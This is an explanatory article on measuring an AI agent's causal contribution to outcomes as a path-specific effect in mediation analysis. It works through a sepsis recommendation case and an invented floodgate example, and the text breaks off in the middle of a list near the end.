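# Measuring an AI agent's causal contribution to outcomes as a path-specific effect

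## What it means to ask how much an agent contributed

An AI agent's causal contribution to an outcome is the part of an effect on that outcome that passes through the agent's actions. A failed treatment or a trading loss usually results partly from an agent's choices and partly from the conditions the agent faced, and the choices tend to depend on those conditions. Mediation analysis, the branch of causal inference that separates an effect by the paths it takes, can measure the agent's part as a path-specific effect. This is the effect of a cause on an outcome along chosen causal paths, while the other paths are held at their reference values.

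*Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) introduces the problem with a standard example from the treatment of sepsis in intensive care. An AI system observes a patient's condition and recommends treatment C. A clinician sees both the patient and the recommendation, and can override it. Suppose the clinician does not override it and the patient dies. A reviewer later finds that the patient would have survived if the AI system had recommended treatment E instead.

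There are two possible reasons why recommending E would have saved the patient. E may be the better treatment. Or E may be no better than C, but so odd a choice for this patient that the clinician would have overridden it and ordered something else that worked instead. Triantafyllou and colleagues conclude that the comparison can mislead anyone who uses it to assess the AI's accountability.

To tell the two explanations apart, the reviewer has to imagine a scenario in which the clinician sees E but everything else proceeds as if the AI had recommended C, as it did. If E is the better treatment and the clinician would have accepted it, the patient in this scenario still gets C and dies, so none of the effect runs through the clinician's reaction. If E would have provoked the override, the patient gets the clinician's alternative and lives, so the whole effect runs through the reaction. Because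 nobody can rerun the actual case this way, the comparison needs a model in which an analyst can switch each influence separately.

### Structural causal models

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each with a function that computes its value from its direct causes and an unobserved noise term. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as an example, without the noise terms. The gas level equals the knob setting (0 to 3) if the gas is connected and 0 otherwise. The flame equals the gas level if someone presses the igniter, and it determines how well the meat cooks if the meat is on the grill. The meat comes out well done if the gas is connected, the knob is at 3, the igniter is pressed and the meat is on the grill.

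The model's graph has an arrow from each direct cause to the variable it affects, so one arrow runs from gas level to flame and another from flame to meat. The graph shows which variables depend on which others but, unlike the equations, not how. Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables the model includes. If the model left out the gas level, the knob would be a direct cause of the flame.

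An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value while leaving every other function in the model unchanged. For example, someone could pour kerosene into the grill and light it, fixing the flame at low regardless of the knob setting. The meat then comes out rare, but the gas level stays at 3, because changing the flame affects only variables downstream of it. A randomised trial is meant to do the same by using a coin flip to decide who takes a drug, so that education or health insurance doesn't affect who takes it.

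The noise terms stand for whatever the model leaves out. Two patients with identical charts can take the same drug and have different outcomes, and the noise term for survival accounts for the difference. Once every noise term has a value, the functions determine everything that happens in the run.

This makes it possible to define a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened in the same case under an intervention that did not take place. An example is the statement that this patient, who died on C, would have lived on E. To calculate a counterfactual, the analyst works out which noise values fit what happened, replaces the function for the variable in question with the hypothetical value, and recomputes everything downstream using the same noise values.

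The total effect is the change in the outcome when the cause changes and everything downstream reacts. Write $Y_x$ for the value the outcome $Y$ takes under an intervention that sets $X$ to $x$, and let $x^*$ be the reference value. The average total effect is then

$$TE = E[Y_x] - E[Y_{x^*}].$$

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients on the drug take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may itself affect the disease. The drug's total effect includes any effect of that aspirin. This total is the right quantity for deciding whether to give the drug to a population with its existing aspirin habits.

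The reviewer in the sepsis case wants something narrower, the total effect for one patient whose history is already known. Triantafyllou and colleagues call this the *total counterfactual effect*. It can differ greatly from the average effect. Suppose C and E each save half of all patients like this one, so that the average total effect of switching from C to E is zero. If E saves exactly the patients whom C fails, a patient who died on C would have lived on E, but if both treatments save the same half, that patient would have died on E too. A trial comparing the two treatments would produce the same figures in both cases.

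### The agent as a variable

An agent fits into this scheme as one more variable, whose function is the agent's policy. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) sets up the model in two stages. At first, every variable in the environment has a function, but the agent's decision $D$ has only a list of the things the agent observes. Choosing a policy then gives $D$ a function that takes the observations, plus a noise term in case the agent randomises, and returns a decision. The result is an ordinary structural causal model, so interventions and counterfactuals apply to the agent exactly as they do to the grill.

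Now let $X$ be some event in the environment that the agent can observe, and let $Y$ depend on both the event and the agent's action:

$$D = \pi(X, U_D), \qquad Y = f(X, D, U_Y).$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and the $U$ terms are noise. Suppose $X$ is a sudden fall in the patient's blood pressure and $D$ is the treatment an AI system chooses, with no clinician in between. The fall damages organs whatever the treatment. It also changes which treatment the system chooses, which in turn affects survival, $Y$. So $X$ affects $Y$ both directly and through $D$, and the total effect of $X$ combines the two. A variable like $D$, on a causal path between a cause and an outcome, is called a mediator.

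Everitt and colleagues define a policy as responding to $X$ if, for some value of $X$ and some setting of the noise, intervening to give $X$ that value changes the decision. This definition only establishes whether the policy responds. A measure of contribution must also determine how much of the change in $Y$ occurs because the decision changed.

If a system gives every patient the same harmful drug, whatever their blood pressure, then none of the effect of a fall in blood pressure runs through that system, because it does not respond to the fall. The drug still causes harm, but that harm is part of a different quantity, the total effect of the choice of drug. A figure for "the agent's contribution" therefore means little until someone has named the cause whose effect is being measured and the reference value it is compared with. A record of the agent's action is also not enough to determine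 the agent's contribution. Two systems may have given the same drug on the same day, one because the blood pressure fell and the other because it always gives that drug, and only the first carries any of the effect of the fall.

The mediator can be a machine or a human decision. In Pearl's drug example, it is a patient's decision to take aspirin. In another of his examples, a firm deciding whether to conceal a decision from a competitor needs to know what the decision would achieve "unmediated by the competitor's reaction". Pearl points out that holding a variable fixed will not always answer such questions. Removing the headaches that a drug causes is different from setting headaches to zero, because people also get headaches for other reasons. Removing only the headaches caused by the drug means disabling the path from drug to headache, which is why the analysis uses paths.

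### Two questions about contribution

The question of how much an agent contributed can mean two things. The first is how much of a circumstance's effect on the outcome runs through the agent's response, as in the blood pressure example. The second is how much of an action's effect runs through the responses of other agents, or through later choices by the agent that took it. The case of the overriding clinician is an example of the second, with the AI's recommendation as the cause and the clinician's decision as the mediator.

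When each party acts once, the same definitions cover both questions, and only the variable labels differ. Over many steps, the question about actions becomes harder because the AI's later recommendations depend on what the clinician did, and the clinician's later decisions depend on those recommendations. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated case in which a failed treatment would have had an 82% chance of success if the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10. The effect of that override passes through every later action of both parties and every later change in the patient's state, and the 82% figure does not measure how much passes through each.

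Software agents built on language models have the same structure. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, contrasts them with a single pass through a neural network, where no later component makes a fresh decision. In an agent's run, a step with almost no direct effect can still have a large total effect by changing a later decision. For example, a search that returns the wrong document does no damage until a later step acts on it. Some attribution methods estimate only the total effect. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026), for instance, uses randomised runs to estimate whether intervening at a particular decision would have changed the result. That may be enough for a user deciding when to interrupt an agent, but someone deciding which component to repair also needs to know the path by which a step affected the result.

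### Where the agent ends

Asking how much an agent contributed presupposes a line between the agent and its environment, and for a software agent there are several reasonable places to draw it. In *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), the policy is the language model alone. The system prompt, tool descriptions and full message history make up the state from which the model decides, and the results of tool calls come from the environment. Mahale divides the system more finely, treating each model call, tool call, retrieval, and memory read or write as a step to which an outcome might be attributable. Randomness also has to be assigned to the agent or the environment. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) uses separate noise terms for the model's text sampling and for the environment, and adds an unobserved variable for task difficulty.

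The answer can depend heavily on what counts as part of the agent. Suppose someone has entered the wrong weight in a patient's record. A dosing calculator reads the weight and sends a dose straight to the infusion pump. A language model reads the calculator's output and decides how closely to monitor the patient. A nurse also sees the recorded weight and acts on it independently. Suppose the error causes 10 units of harm: 2 through the nurse, 5 through the pump and 3 through the monitoring decision. (Real effects seldom add up so neatly.) If the agent is the language model alone, 3 of the 10 units come through its response. If the agent also includes the calculator as one of its tools, 8 units come through the agent.

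A model may hand part of a task to a sub-agent. If we draw the model's boundary to exclude the sub-agent, an effect that passes through the sub-agent is an effect through another agent. If the boundary includes the sub-agent, the same effect runs through the first agent's own later behaviour. We also have to decide whether an old note in memory that shapes today's action is part of the agent's response or one of the circumstances it met.

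Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that this sort of relativity is unavoidable. They hold that any measurement of agency, a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, depends on a reference frame, which includes a choice of boundary. They borrow Niels Bohr's example of a person using a stick, which may or may not count as part of the person depending on the activity. A closer parallel to software is a learning algorithm that runs on a neural network. The agent could be the whole network together with its random number generator, or only the last few layers. Abel and colleagues cite a result by Nan Jiang that basic quantities such as the optimal policy change with this choice. They argue for the general claim philosophically and don't offer a formal proof.

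The point about boundaries also applies to contribution, even if one rejects the thesis about agency. The measure is still not arbitrary. Once the variables and the boundary are chosen, a given structural causal model determines a single value for the effect through the agent, so two analysts who accept the same model and boundary will agree on it. They may well disagree about the boundary, though. A developer who counts only what ran through the language model will often report a smaller contribution than a hospital that counts the model and its tools together because it bought them as one product. Any figure for an agent's contribution therefore needs a statement of what counted as the agent.

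### Origins

The geneticist Sewall Wright invented path analysis in 1918, but it met with little immediate interest, according to *Wright's path analysis* (2024). His method and its successors in the social sciences relied mostly on linear equations, where the effect along a path is a product of coefficients. Robins and Greenland's *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (1992) did not require linearity, and showed that randomising the exposure alone cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. According to Pearl's *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation* (2014), researchers then abandoned the subject for nine years, until his 2001 paper gave conditions under which data determine these effects and extended the definitions to arbitrary sets of paths. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl's *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*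 (2005) worked out which path-specific effects experiments can determine. In 2024 Triantafyllou and colleagues extended this analysis to settings where several agents act over time, with a measure of the effect that one agent's action has through the later actions of chosen agents. Mahale observes that attribution methods for software agents developed without reference to the mediation literature.

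## Defining the effect that runs through the agent's response

Suppose an AI agent controls a floodgate on a river above a town. Let $X$ be the weather (1 for a storm, 0 for calm), $D$ the agent's action (gate open or shut) and $Y$ the outcome (1 if the town floods, 0 if not). A storm affects flooding directly through the rain and indirectly through the agent, which opens the gate more often in storms. The following invented probabilities describe the whole system.

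| Weather | Probability that the agent opens the gate | Probability of a flood, gate shut | Probability of a flood, gate open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Storm | 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

In calm weather the town floods with probability 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.047. In a storm the probability is 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.30. The total effect of the storm is 0.30 − 0.047 = 0.253. The agent responds as it normally does in both cases, so we can't tell from the total effect whether its response helped.

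### Holding the gate fixed

The simplest way to take the agent's response out of the comparison is to hold the gate in one position. The controlled direct effect is the change in the outcome when the cause changes while the mediator stays at a chosen value $d$:

$$CDE(d) = E[Y_{x,d}] - E[Y_{x^*,d}].$$

A storm raises the probability of a flood by 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65 if someone chains the gate shut, and by 0.20 − 0.02 = 0.18 if someone chains it open. These are the controlled direct effects, one for each gate position, and they don't depend on how the agent behaves.

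The controlled direct effect has no indirect counterpart. To isolate the agent's path, we would have to block the direct path from storm to flood and leave the path through the gate open. Holding the gate fixed blocks the agent's path, and holding the weather fixed blocks both. Avin and colleagues note that it is unclear what values the other variables would have to take.

Subtracting a controlled direct effect from the total effect doesn't isolate the effect that runs through the agent's response. The remainder makes the same agent look protective if the direct effect is measured with the gate chained shut (0.253 − 0.65 = −0.397) and harmful if it is measured with the gate chained open (0.253 − 0.18 = +0.073). The remainder can also be far from zero for an agent that ignores the weather. If an agent opened the gate on a random half of all days, the total effect would be 0.415 and the remainder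 against the shut gate would be −0.235, even though none of the storm's effect would run through the agent's response.

### Natural effects

Pearl solved this in 2001 by letting the mediator take the value it would have had in the other weather. The natural direct effect is

$$NDE(x, x^*) = E[Y_{x,D_{x^*}}] - E[Y_{x^*}],$$

where $D_{x^*}$ is the action the agent would have taken under the reference value. Here the reference is calm. The storm reaches the river, but the agent acts as it would have acted on the same day in calm weather, opening the gate with probability 0.1. The flood probability is then 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.65, and the natural direct effect is 0.65 − 0.047 = 0.603. (It is a coincidence that 0.65 is also the controlled direct effect for a shut gate.) In this example the natural direct effect is also an average of the two controlled effects, weighted by how often the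 gate is shut or open in calm weather: 0.9 × 0.65 + 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.603.

The natural indirect effect reverses the arrangement. The weather stays calm, but the agent acts as it would have in a storm:

$$NIE(x, x^*) = E[Y_{x^*,D_x}] - E[Y_{x^*}].$$

The flood probability becomes 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.026, so the natural indirect effect is 0.026 − 0.047 = −0.021. Both calculations assume that no unobserved factor influences both the agent's choice and the flood, one of the conditions for estimating these effects from data.

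A treatment can have a positive controlled direct effect but no natural direct effect. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when on a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only in combination with aspirin. The drug has no natural direct effect on this patient, because the patient would not have taken aspirin without it. If a doctor gives the patient aspirin with or without the drug, the controlled direct effect is positive.

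Some epidemiologists prefer controlled effects. Naimi et al. (2014) argue that natural effects are by definition hard to interpret, and that controlled effects may serve public health questions better. This is a good argument when the decision is whether to chain the gate, but it is less persuasive when the question concerns the agent's response, because a controlled effect contains no information about that response.

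### Two figures for the same agent

The table below gives the probability of a flood for each of the four combinations of weather and behaviour.

| | Agent acts as it would in calm weather | Agent acts as it would in a storm |
|---|---|---|
| River gets calm weather | 0.047 | 0.026 |
| River gets a storm | 0.65 | 0.30 |

The natural indirect effect, −0.021, is the change along the top row. The change along the bottom row, 0.30 − 0.65 = −0.35, is the agent's contribution measured in the storm. The agent and its policy are the same in both rows, and in both the storm raises the probability of an open gate by 0.7. The rows differ because opening the gate lowers the flood probability by only 0.03 in calm weather, compared with 0.50 in a storm. Multiplying these effects by 0.7 gives −0.021 and −0.35.

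Both figures are legitimate because they are useful for different questions. The calm figure is the effect of a false alarm, in which the agent reacts to a storm that never reaches the river. The effect is small because flooding was already unlikely. Pearl gives a commercial example, in which a firm wants to know what it would gain by bluffing a competitor into believing that it has made some decision. The storm figure corresponds to a missed alarm. If the agent failed to notice a real storm and carried on as usual, the flood probability would rise from 0.30 to 0.65. A town reviewing how the agent handled last week's storm needs the storm figure, and would badly underrate the agent if it used the calm figure of −0.021. Because the effect of opening the gate depends on the weather, a report of either figure must state its reference world.

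The choice also determines whether the parts add up. The natural direct effect plus the contribution measured in the storm gives the total:

$$0.603 - 0.35 = 0.253.$$

The natural direct effect plus the natural indirect effect gives 0.603 − 0.021 = 0.582, which is more than twice the total effect. Both effects start from the calm world and change one thing, so neither includes the extra benefit of opening the gate in a storm rather than in calm weather. That missing part is −0.35 − (−0.021) = −0.329 and is called the mediated interaction. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015) observe in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* that statistical analyses often treat it as a nuisance, but for this floodgate it is nearly all of what the agent achieves in a storm.

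Pearl's identity gives the correct sum in general:

$$TE(x, x^*) = NDE(x, x^*) - NIE(x^*, x).$$

The last term is the indirect effect of the reverse change, from storm to calm. It starts in the storm and switches the agent back to its calm-weather behaviour, which raises the flood probability by 0.65 − 0.30 = 0.35. This is the effect of undoing the agent's response, so the identity subtracts it. The proof only requires adding and subtracting the same quantity:

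$$E[Y_x] - E[Y_{x^*}] = \big(E[Y_{x,D_{x^*}}] - E[Y_{x^*}]\big) + \big(E[Y_x] - E[Y_{x,D_{x^*}}]\big).$$

In the table, this route goes down the left column and then along the bottom row. The other route goes along the top row and then down the right column, which gives −0.021 + 0.274 = 0.253. The storm's direct effect is 0.274 on this second route instead of 0.603, because the gate is usually open. In a linear model without interaction, reversing a change reverses the sign of its effect, so both routes give the same split and the ordinary sum works.

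Papers name these effects differently, which can mislead readers. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, 2020) describes both routes using an older pair of names, under which −0.021 is the "pure" indirect effect and −0.35 is the "total" indirect effect. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (Steen and Vansteelandt, 2018) uses "natural indirect effect" for the quantity that equals −0.35 here, whereas Pearl uses it for −0.021. Pearl objected to using the term for the −0.35 quantity in 2014, arguing that this defines the indirect effect as what remains of the total effect after subtracting the direct effect, so it no longer describes the same change from reference to new value as the other effects do.

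Pearl nevertheless interprets the leftover quantity as the part of the effect "owed to" mediation, while the natural indirect effect is the part "explained by" mediation. In his invented example, a training programme raises the share of students passing an exam by 0.46, partly by getting them to do more homework. If the programme could not change their homework, 0.32 of the gain would remain, so 0.14 is owed to the homework. But if students did the extra homework without the programme, the pass rate would rise by only 0.035, which is the part explained by homework. The gap can be larger still. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Mackenzie in which a drug activates a protein and the two then attack a disease together. Neither does anything alone, so the natural direct and indirect effects are both zero even though the drug works.

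Kawakami and Tian (2026), in *Cumulative Natural Direct and Indirect Effects for Causal Mediation Analysis*, regard this dependence on the reference as a defect. They construct a model of smoking in which the harm from starting runs entirely through blood pressure, while the benefit of quitting doesn't run through blood pressure at all. For causes that vary continuously, they propose adding up the direct and indirect effects of many tiny changes. Reversing the direction of the change then reverses the signs of the two totals but leaves their sizes the same. That could suit rainfall measured in millimetres. With only two kinds of weather, there are no small steps to add up, and a single figure would also hide that the agent's response matters in storms and hardly matters otherwise.

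### Choosing the paths

Direct and indirect effects are enough when the agent is the only mediator. Larger systems need a definition that works for any set of paths. Avin and colleagues start from the causal graph and choose a subgraph $g$, consisting of the arrows that will stay active. Each variable's direct causes then fall into two groups: $pa_i(g)$, whose arrows into the variable are active, and $pa_i(\bar g)$, whose arrows are inactive. A new function replaces each function in the model:

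$$f_i^{\,g}(pa_i(g), u) = f_i(pa_i(g),\, pa_i(\bar g)^*,\, u).$$

The starred term contains the values that the inactive causes would have had under the reference value $x^*$, with the same noise. Inactive arrows stay in the model but always carry these values. The path-specific effect is the total effect of $X$ on $Y$ in this modified model.

For the effect through the floodgate agent, keep the arrows from weather to agent and from agent to flood, and deactivate the arrow from weather to flood:

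$$D = \pi(X, U_D), \qquad Y = f(0, D, U_Y).$$

Changing $X$ from 0 to 1 in this model changes only what the agent does, and the effect is −0.021. If only the direct arrow is active, the flood function becomes $f(X, D_0, U_Y)$ and the effect is 0.603. With the storm as the reference, changing the weather to calm along the agent's path gives the storm figure of +0.35, which is the reversed indirect effect from Pearl's identity.

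Now add a human operator at a reservoir upstream, who sees the weather and decides how much water to release. The agent sees both the weather and the release before it sets the gate. The town may want only the effect of the agent's own reaction to the storm, without any change in the gate that comes from the operator releasing a different amount of water. The natural indirect effect through the gate is too broad, because it includes both. The construction isolates the agent's own reaction by deactivating two arrows, from weather to flood and from weather to operator. If $R$ is the operator's release, the flood outcome in the modified model is

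$$Y_{x^*,\; R_{x^*},\; D_{x, R_{x^*}}}.$$

*Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding* (2012) gives a rule for building such expressions by working backwards from the outcome. For the flood, we set the direct weather input to calm, because the arrow from weather to flood is inactive. We set the release to what the operator would choose in calm weather, and the gate position to what the agent would choose on seeing a storm and that same release.

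Separate path-specific effects need not sum to the total effect either. Zhang and Bareinboim (2018) point out in *Non-Parametric Path Analysis in Structural Causal Models* that this prevents comparing the paths' relative strengths, and that a suitable baseline can be hard to choose in a nonlinear model.

### The policy and the single action

In all these definitions, the mediator is the agent's action, and the policy determines what that action would be in each kind of weather. The total effect of a single action is a different quantity. Opening the gate in a storm lowers the flood probability by 0.50 compared with leaving it shut, whatever led the agent to open it, but only some of that reduction is due to the agent's response to the storm.

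Suppose a storm never makes the agent keep shut a gate that it would have opened in calm weather. Then the agent would open the gate in either weather on 10% of days, in neither on 20%, and only in a storm on 70%. The storm changes the agent's action only on that 70% of days, which gives 0.7 × −0.50 = −0.35. If a log shows the gate was open during a storm, there is a one in eight chance (0.1 out of 0.8) that the agent would have opened it in calm weather too, in which case none of the storm's effect ran through the agent that day.

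A direct experiment may be possible for the policy as a whole. Robins and colleagues suggest splitting the cause into components, each with its own route to the outcome. Their example is a nicotine-free cigarette. If nicotine harms the heart only by raising blood pressure, and the other toxins don't affect blood pressure, then outcomes in people who smoke these cigarettes show what smoking would do if blood pressure stayed at a non-smoker's level. For the floodgate, the two components are the weather reading sent to the agent and the rain that falls on the river. An engineer could send the agent a calm reading during a storm, preferably in a simulation, and count the floods, which would occur about 65% of the time.

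This works only if the agent has no other way to detect the storm and the reading affects flooding only through the agent. The first condition fails if the agent is a human gatekeeper who can hear the rain. The experiment gives an average over many runs, so it can't show what the agent would have done in calm weather on one particular past day unless someone can also reproduce that day's noise.

The strength of an agent's response doesn't measure how good its policy is. An agent that always opened the gate would have no mediated effect, yet the town would flood in 20% of storms instead of 30%. Triantafyllou and colleagues show that when an agent acts more than once, fixing its later actions gives a different effect from letting its policy keep responding.

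### A baseline without the agent

Another way to measure an agent's contribution is to compare the outcome with what would have happened without the agent. This comparison requires an assumption about what would then determine the gate's position. If the gate would stay shut, the flood probability in a storm is 0.70 without the agent, and the agent lowers it by 0.40. If the gate would stay open, the probability is 0.20, and the agent raises it by 0.10. If the town would otherwise have employed a gatekeeper, the comparison is with that gatekeeper. *Guide to Decomposition of Causal Effects Into Mediation, Interaction, and Direct Effects* describes the controlled direct effect as the effect "in the absence of the mediator". For a gate, that description makes sense only after someone has decided which position counts as absence.

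Even with a shut gate as the agreed baseline, comparing the outcome with what would have happened without the agent gives −0.40 rather than −0.35. The extra 0.05 comes from the 10% of days on which the agent would have opened the gate in any weather. The comparison therefore combines the agent's habits with its response to the storm.

A four-part decomposition by VanderWeele, which *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* sets out, keeps them apart. With the shut gate as the fixed level, the storm's total effect is

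$$0.253 = 0.65 - 0.047 - 0.329 - 0.021.$$

The first term is the effect of the storm with the gate always shut. The second, −0.047, arises because the agent's habitual openings prevent more floods in a storm than in calm weather. The last two, the mediated interaction and the natural indirect effect, add up to −0.35, the effect that runs through the agent's response. A town deciding whether to install the agent should count the effect of the habitual openings as well as that of the response, and should compare the agent with whatever would replace it. If the question is how much of the storm's effect ran through the agent's reaction, the habitual openings belong in the baseline.

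## What must be known to estimate the effect

The floodgate table gave the true probabilities, but a real analyst would have only a record of the weather, the gate position and whether the town flooded on past days. An effect is identifiable if the causal graph and the available data together determine its value. If they don't, more data of the same kind won't help, because models that give different values for the effect would fit even an unlimited record equally well.

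If nothing influences both the weather and flooding, the total effect of a storm is the flood rate on stormy days minus the flood rate on calm days. The effect through the agent also requires $E[Y_{x,D_{x^*}}]$, the flood rate when a storm reaches the river but the agent acts as it would have on the same day in calm weather. The record contains no such days, so the analyst has to estimate this rate by combining information from stormy and calm days.

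### The mediation formula

Pearl's mediation formula combines them as follows:

$$E[Y_{x,D_{x^*}}] = \sum_c \sum_d E[Y\mid x,d,c]\;P(d\mid x^*,c)\;P(c).$$

Here $C$ stands for background variables that the event does not affect, such as the season. The formula weights the flood rate in storms for each gate position by how often the agent chose that position in calm weather. With no background variables, this is the earlier calculation, which gave 0.65.

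The derivation, which Robins and colleagues set out line by line, shows where each condition comes in. For days with the same background $c$,

$$\begin{aligned}
E[Y_{x,D_{x^*}}\mid c] &= \sum_d E[Y_{x,d}\mid D_{x^*}=d,\,c]\;P(D_{x^*}=d\mid c)\\
&= \sum_d E[Y_{x,d}\mid c]\;P(D_{x^*}=d\mid c)\\
&= \sum_d E[Y\mid x,d,c]\;P(d\mid x^*,c).
\end{aligned}$$

The first line follows from the ordinary rules of probability. The second line drops $D_{x^*}=d$ from the flood term. This requires independence across worlds, meaning that knowing what the agent would have done in calm weather must not help predict what the river would do in a storm.

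The third line replaces counterfactuals with recorded frequencies. For the flood term, this requires that no unmeasured common cause links the event or the action to the outcome. For the action term, it requires that no unmeasured common cause links the event to the action. Both terms also need enough variation in the record and rely on consistency, which here means that a gate the agent opens has the same effect as one an engineer opens.

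### Common causes

Suppose the operators install a more cautious version of the agent every winter, when storms are frequent. The agent's behaviour on stormy days then depends partly on its version, so the season is a common cause of the event and the action. If the river also runs higher in winter, the season is a common cause of the event and the outcome too. Recording the season would deal with both problems, as would recording both the version and the river level at the start of each day. Randomising the weather in a simulation would also deal with them.

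Randomising the weather does not remove common causes of the action and the outcome. Suppose the agent reads a river gauge whose readings are missing from the record. In one storm in five, the river is already so high that the agent keeps the gate shut to protect the gate's motor, and the town floods 70% of the time. In all other storms the agent opens the gate, and the town floods 20% of the time. In both cases, the gate's position has no effect on flooding. The record would match the earlier table exactly. The mediation formula would therefore estimate that the agent lowers the flood probability by 0.35 in a storm, but the true figure is zero. The estimated total effect would still be correct, so it would not reveal the mistake.

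This condition is easier to meet for software agents than for people. Anything that influences a software agent's action does so through its inputs, its code or the random numbers it draws. If the record contains all the inputs and the code version, the analyst can compare days on which these are the same. On those days the action varies only because of the random draws, which are unrelated to the river. In practice a language model's full context rarely repeats, so the analyst has to summarise it, and the summary may omit something that matters.

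Randomising the action is a more direct remedy. On a small random share of occasions, the operators can record the agent's choice and then set the gate by a coin flip. Comparing floods between the two gate positions on those occasions gives the effect of the gate position, even if the agent saw something the record lacks.

Other AI systems can also introduce hidden common causes. Suppose a second agent controls releases from the upstream reservoir, and both agents run on the same base model. A badly formatted river bulletin could mislead both, so that the gate tends to stay shut on days when the reservoir releases too much water. The flood rate with the gate shut would then include the effects of the other agent's mistakes. The analyst can correct for this if the record includes the bulletin. Sharing a model doesn't cause this problem by itself while the weights stay the same, but an unrecorded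 update to the model would.

Adjusting for a common cause of the agent's action and the outcome works only if the event does not change that cause. If a storm changes how much water the reservoir releases, and the release affects both the gate agent and the flood, even a complete record of releases is generally not enough to identify the storm's effect on the flood through the gate.

### Enough variation

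To use the formula, we need data on each gate position in each kind of weather. The tutorial *Applied mediation analyses* states this as two requirements: every value of the cause must have a non-zero probability at every value of the background variables, and every value of the mediator must have a non-zero probability at every combination of cause and background variables.

An agent that opened the gate in every storm would violate the second requirement. The formula puts a weight of 0.9 on the flood rate in storms with the gate shut, but the record would contain no such storms. If the agent left the gate shut in one storm in a thousand, the effect would be identifiable, but nearly all of the estimate would depend on those few storms.

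A fuller record can make this problem worse. If an agent always responds to the same inputs in the same way, its actions don't vary across days with identical inputs, so comparing only those days leaves the analyst with no variation to use. Randomising some of the agent's actions restores the variation, but doing so in real storms would put the town at risk.

### Independence across worlds

In symbols, this condition is

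$$Y_{x,d} \perp D_{x^*} \mid C \quad \text{for every } d.$$

The cross-world independence assumption can fail even if every condition about common causes holds. *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (Andrews and Didelez, 2020) gives a hypothetical example in which knee replacement affects quality of life partly through walking speed. A genetic marker slows people who still have their natural knee but does not affect an artificial joint. The marker also makes surgical scars heal badly, which affects quality of life only in people who have had the surgery. It is therefore not a common cause of walking speed and quality of life in either group. But the natural direct effect combines a patient's quality of life after surgery with the same patient's walking speed without it, and the marker affects both.

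The same thing could happen at the floodgate. Suppose a maintenance crew is on site on a random 10% of days. In calm weather the agent opens the gate only when the crew asks it to. In storms it ignores the crew, who lay sandbags instead. With the gate shut in a storm, the town floods 25% of the time if the crew is there and 75% of the time if not. With the gate open, it floods 20% of the time with or without the sandbags. These figures again average out to those in the original table.

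The true value of $E[Y_{x,D_{x^*}}]$ is now 0.1 × 0.20 + 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.695, because the days when the agent would have left the gate shut are the days without sandbags. The formula still gives 0.65, so it puts the agent's contribution in a storm at −0.35 instead of the true −0.395.

An experiment that randomised both the weather and the gate position would not expose the error, because it would reproduce the four flood rates in the table with or without a crew. Robins and Greenland pointed out that a test would require observing the same case under both conditions, with nothing carried over from one to the other. This is rarely possible with patients or rivers, though an engineer can sometimes restore a software agent to an earlier state and run it again.

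Researchers disagree about whether to assume independence across worlds, which experiments cannot check. Pearl's models have mutually independent noise terms, which imply this independence. Robins prefers models that assume only independences within a single world, which an experiment could in principle refute. The same graph can therefore give a single number for an effect under Pearl's assumptions but only a range under Robins's. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that no physical experiment can ensure the cross-world condition, and *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) adds that it cannot be falsified. Nabi and Benkeser (2026), in *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures*, describe natural effects and the assumptions behind them as still controversial. Andrews and Didelez accept the criticisms but still think mediation analysis is useful, provided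 that researchers use knowledge of the case to argue for the assumption.

That argument is unusually strong for a software agent with a complete record of its inputs, which a human gatekeeper lacks. If the only input the storm changes is the weather reading, then on days when the other inputs are the same, only random draws determine what the agent would have done in calm weather. The engineers know that those draws are unrelated to the river, so the independence follows from how the system works, without any experiment. In the example above, the crew's request is one of the agent's inputs, so a full record would contain it.

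We can also drop the assumption and calculate a range. The agent would leave the gate shut on 90% of days if they were calm, and the town would flood on 70% of days if they were stormy and the gate were shut. These two sets of days must overlap on between 60% and 70% of all days. For an open gate the figures are 10% and 20%, so the overlap is between 0 and 10%. Adding the two overlaps puts $E[Y_{x,D_{x^*}}]$ between 0.60 and 0.80. The agent's contribution in a storm is then between −0.50 and −0.30, so the agent must have been protective. The same calculation for the calm-weather figure of −0.021 gives a range from −0.047 to +0.023, so its sign is unknown.

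Robins and Richardson derived these bounds assuming that all the other conditions hold. *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (2025) describes the bounds as valid but potentially wider than necessary.

Andrews and Didelez simulated 327,680 versions of their knee example to see how large the error could be. With a yes-or-no outcome and plausible settings, the formula was wrong by at most about 0.04. An error of that size can still be a large share of a small effect. In one case, the true direct effect was −0.055 and the formula gave −0.017. The bounds for that case ran from −0.424 to 0.566. With a continuous outcome, errors reached about three residual standard deviations.

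### Splitting the cause

Robins and colleagues reply that splitting the cause, as in the earlier experiment with the weather reading, makes the cross-world assumption unnecessary. Let $r$ be the reading sent to the agent and $w$ the weather that reaches the river. The two have always matched in the past, so the record covers only two of the four combinations. Predicting a third, a calm reading during a storm, requires two conditions:

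- The probability of each gate position depends on the reading $r$ but not on the actual weather $w$.
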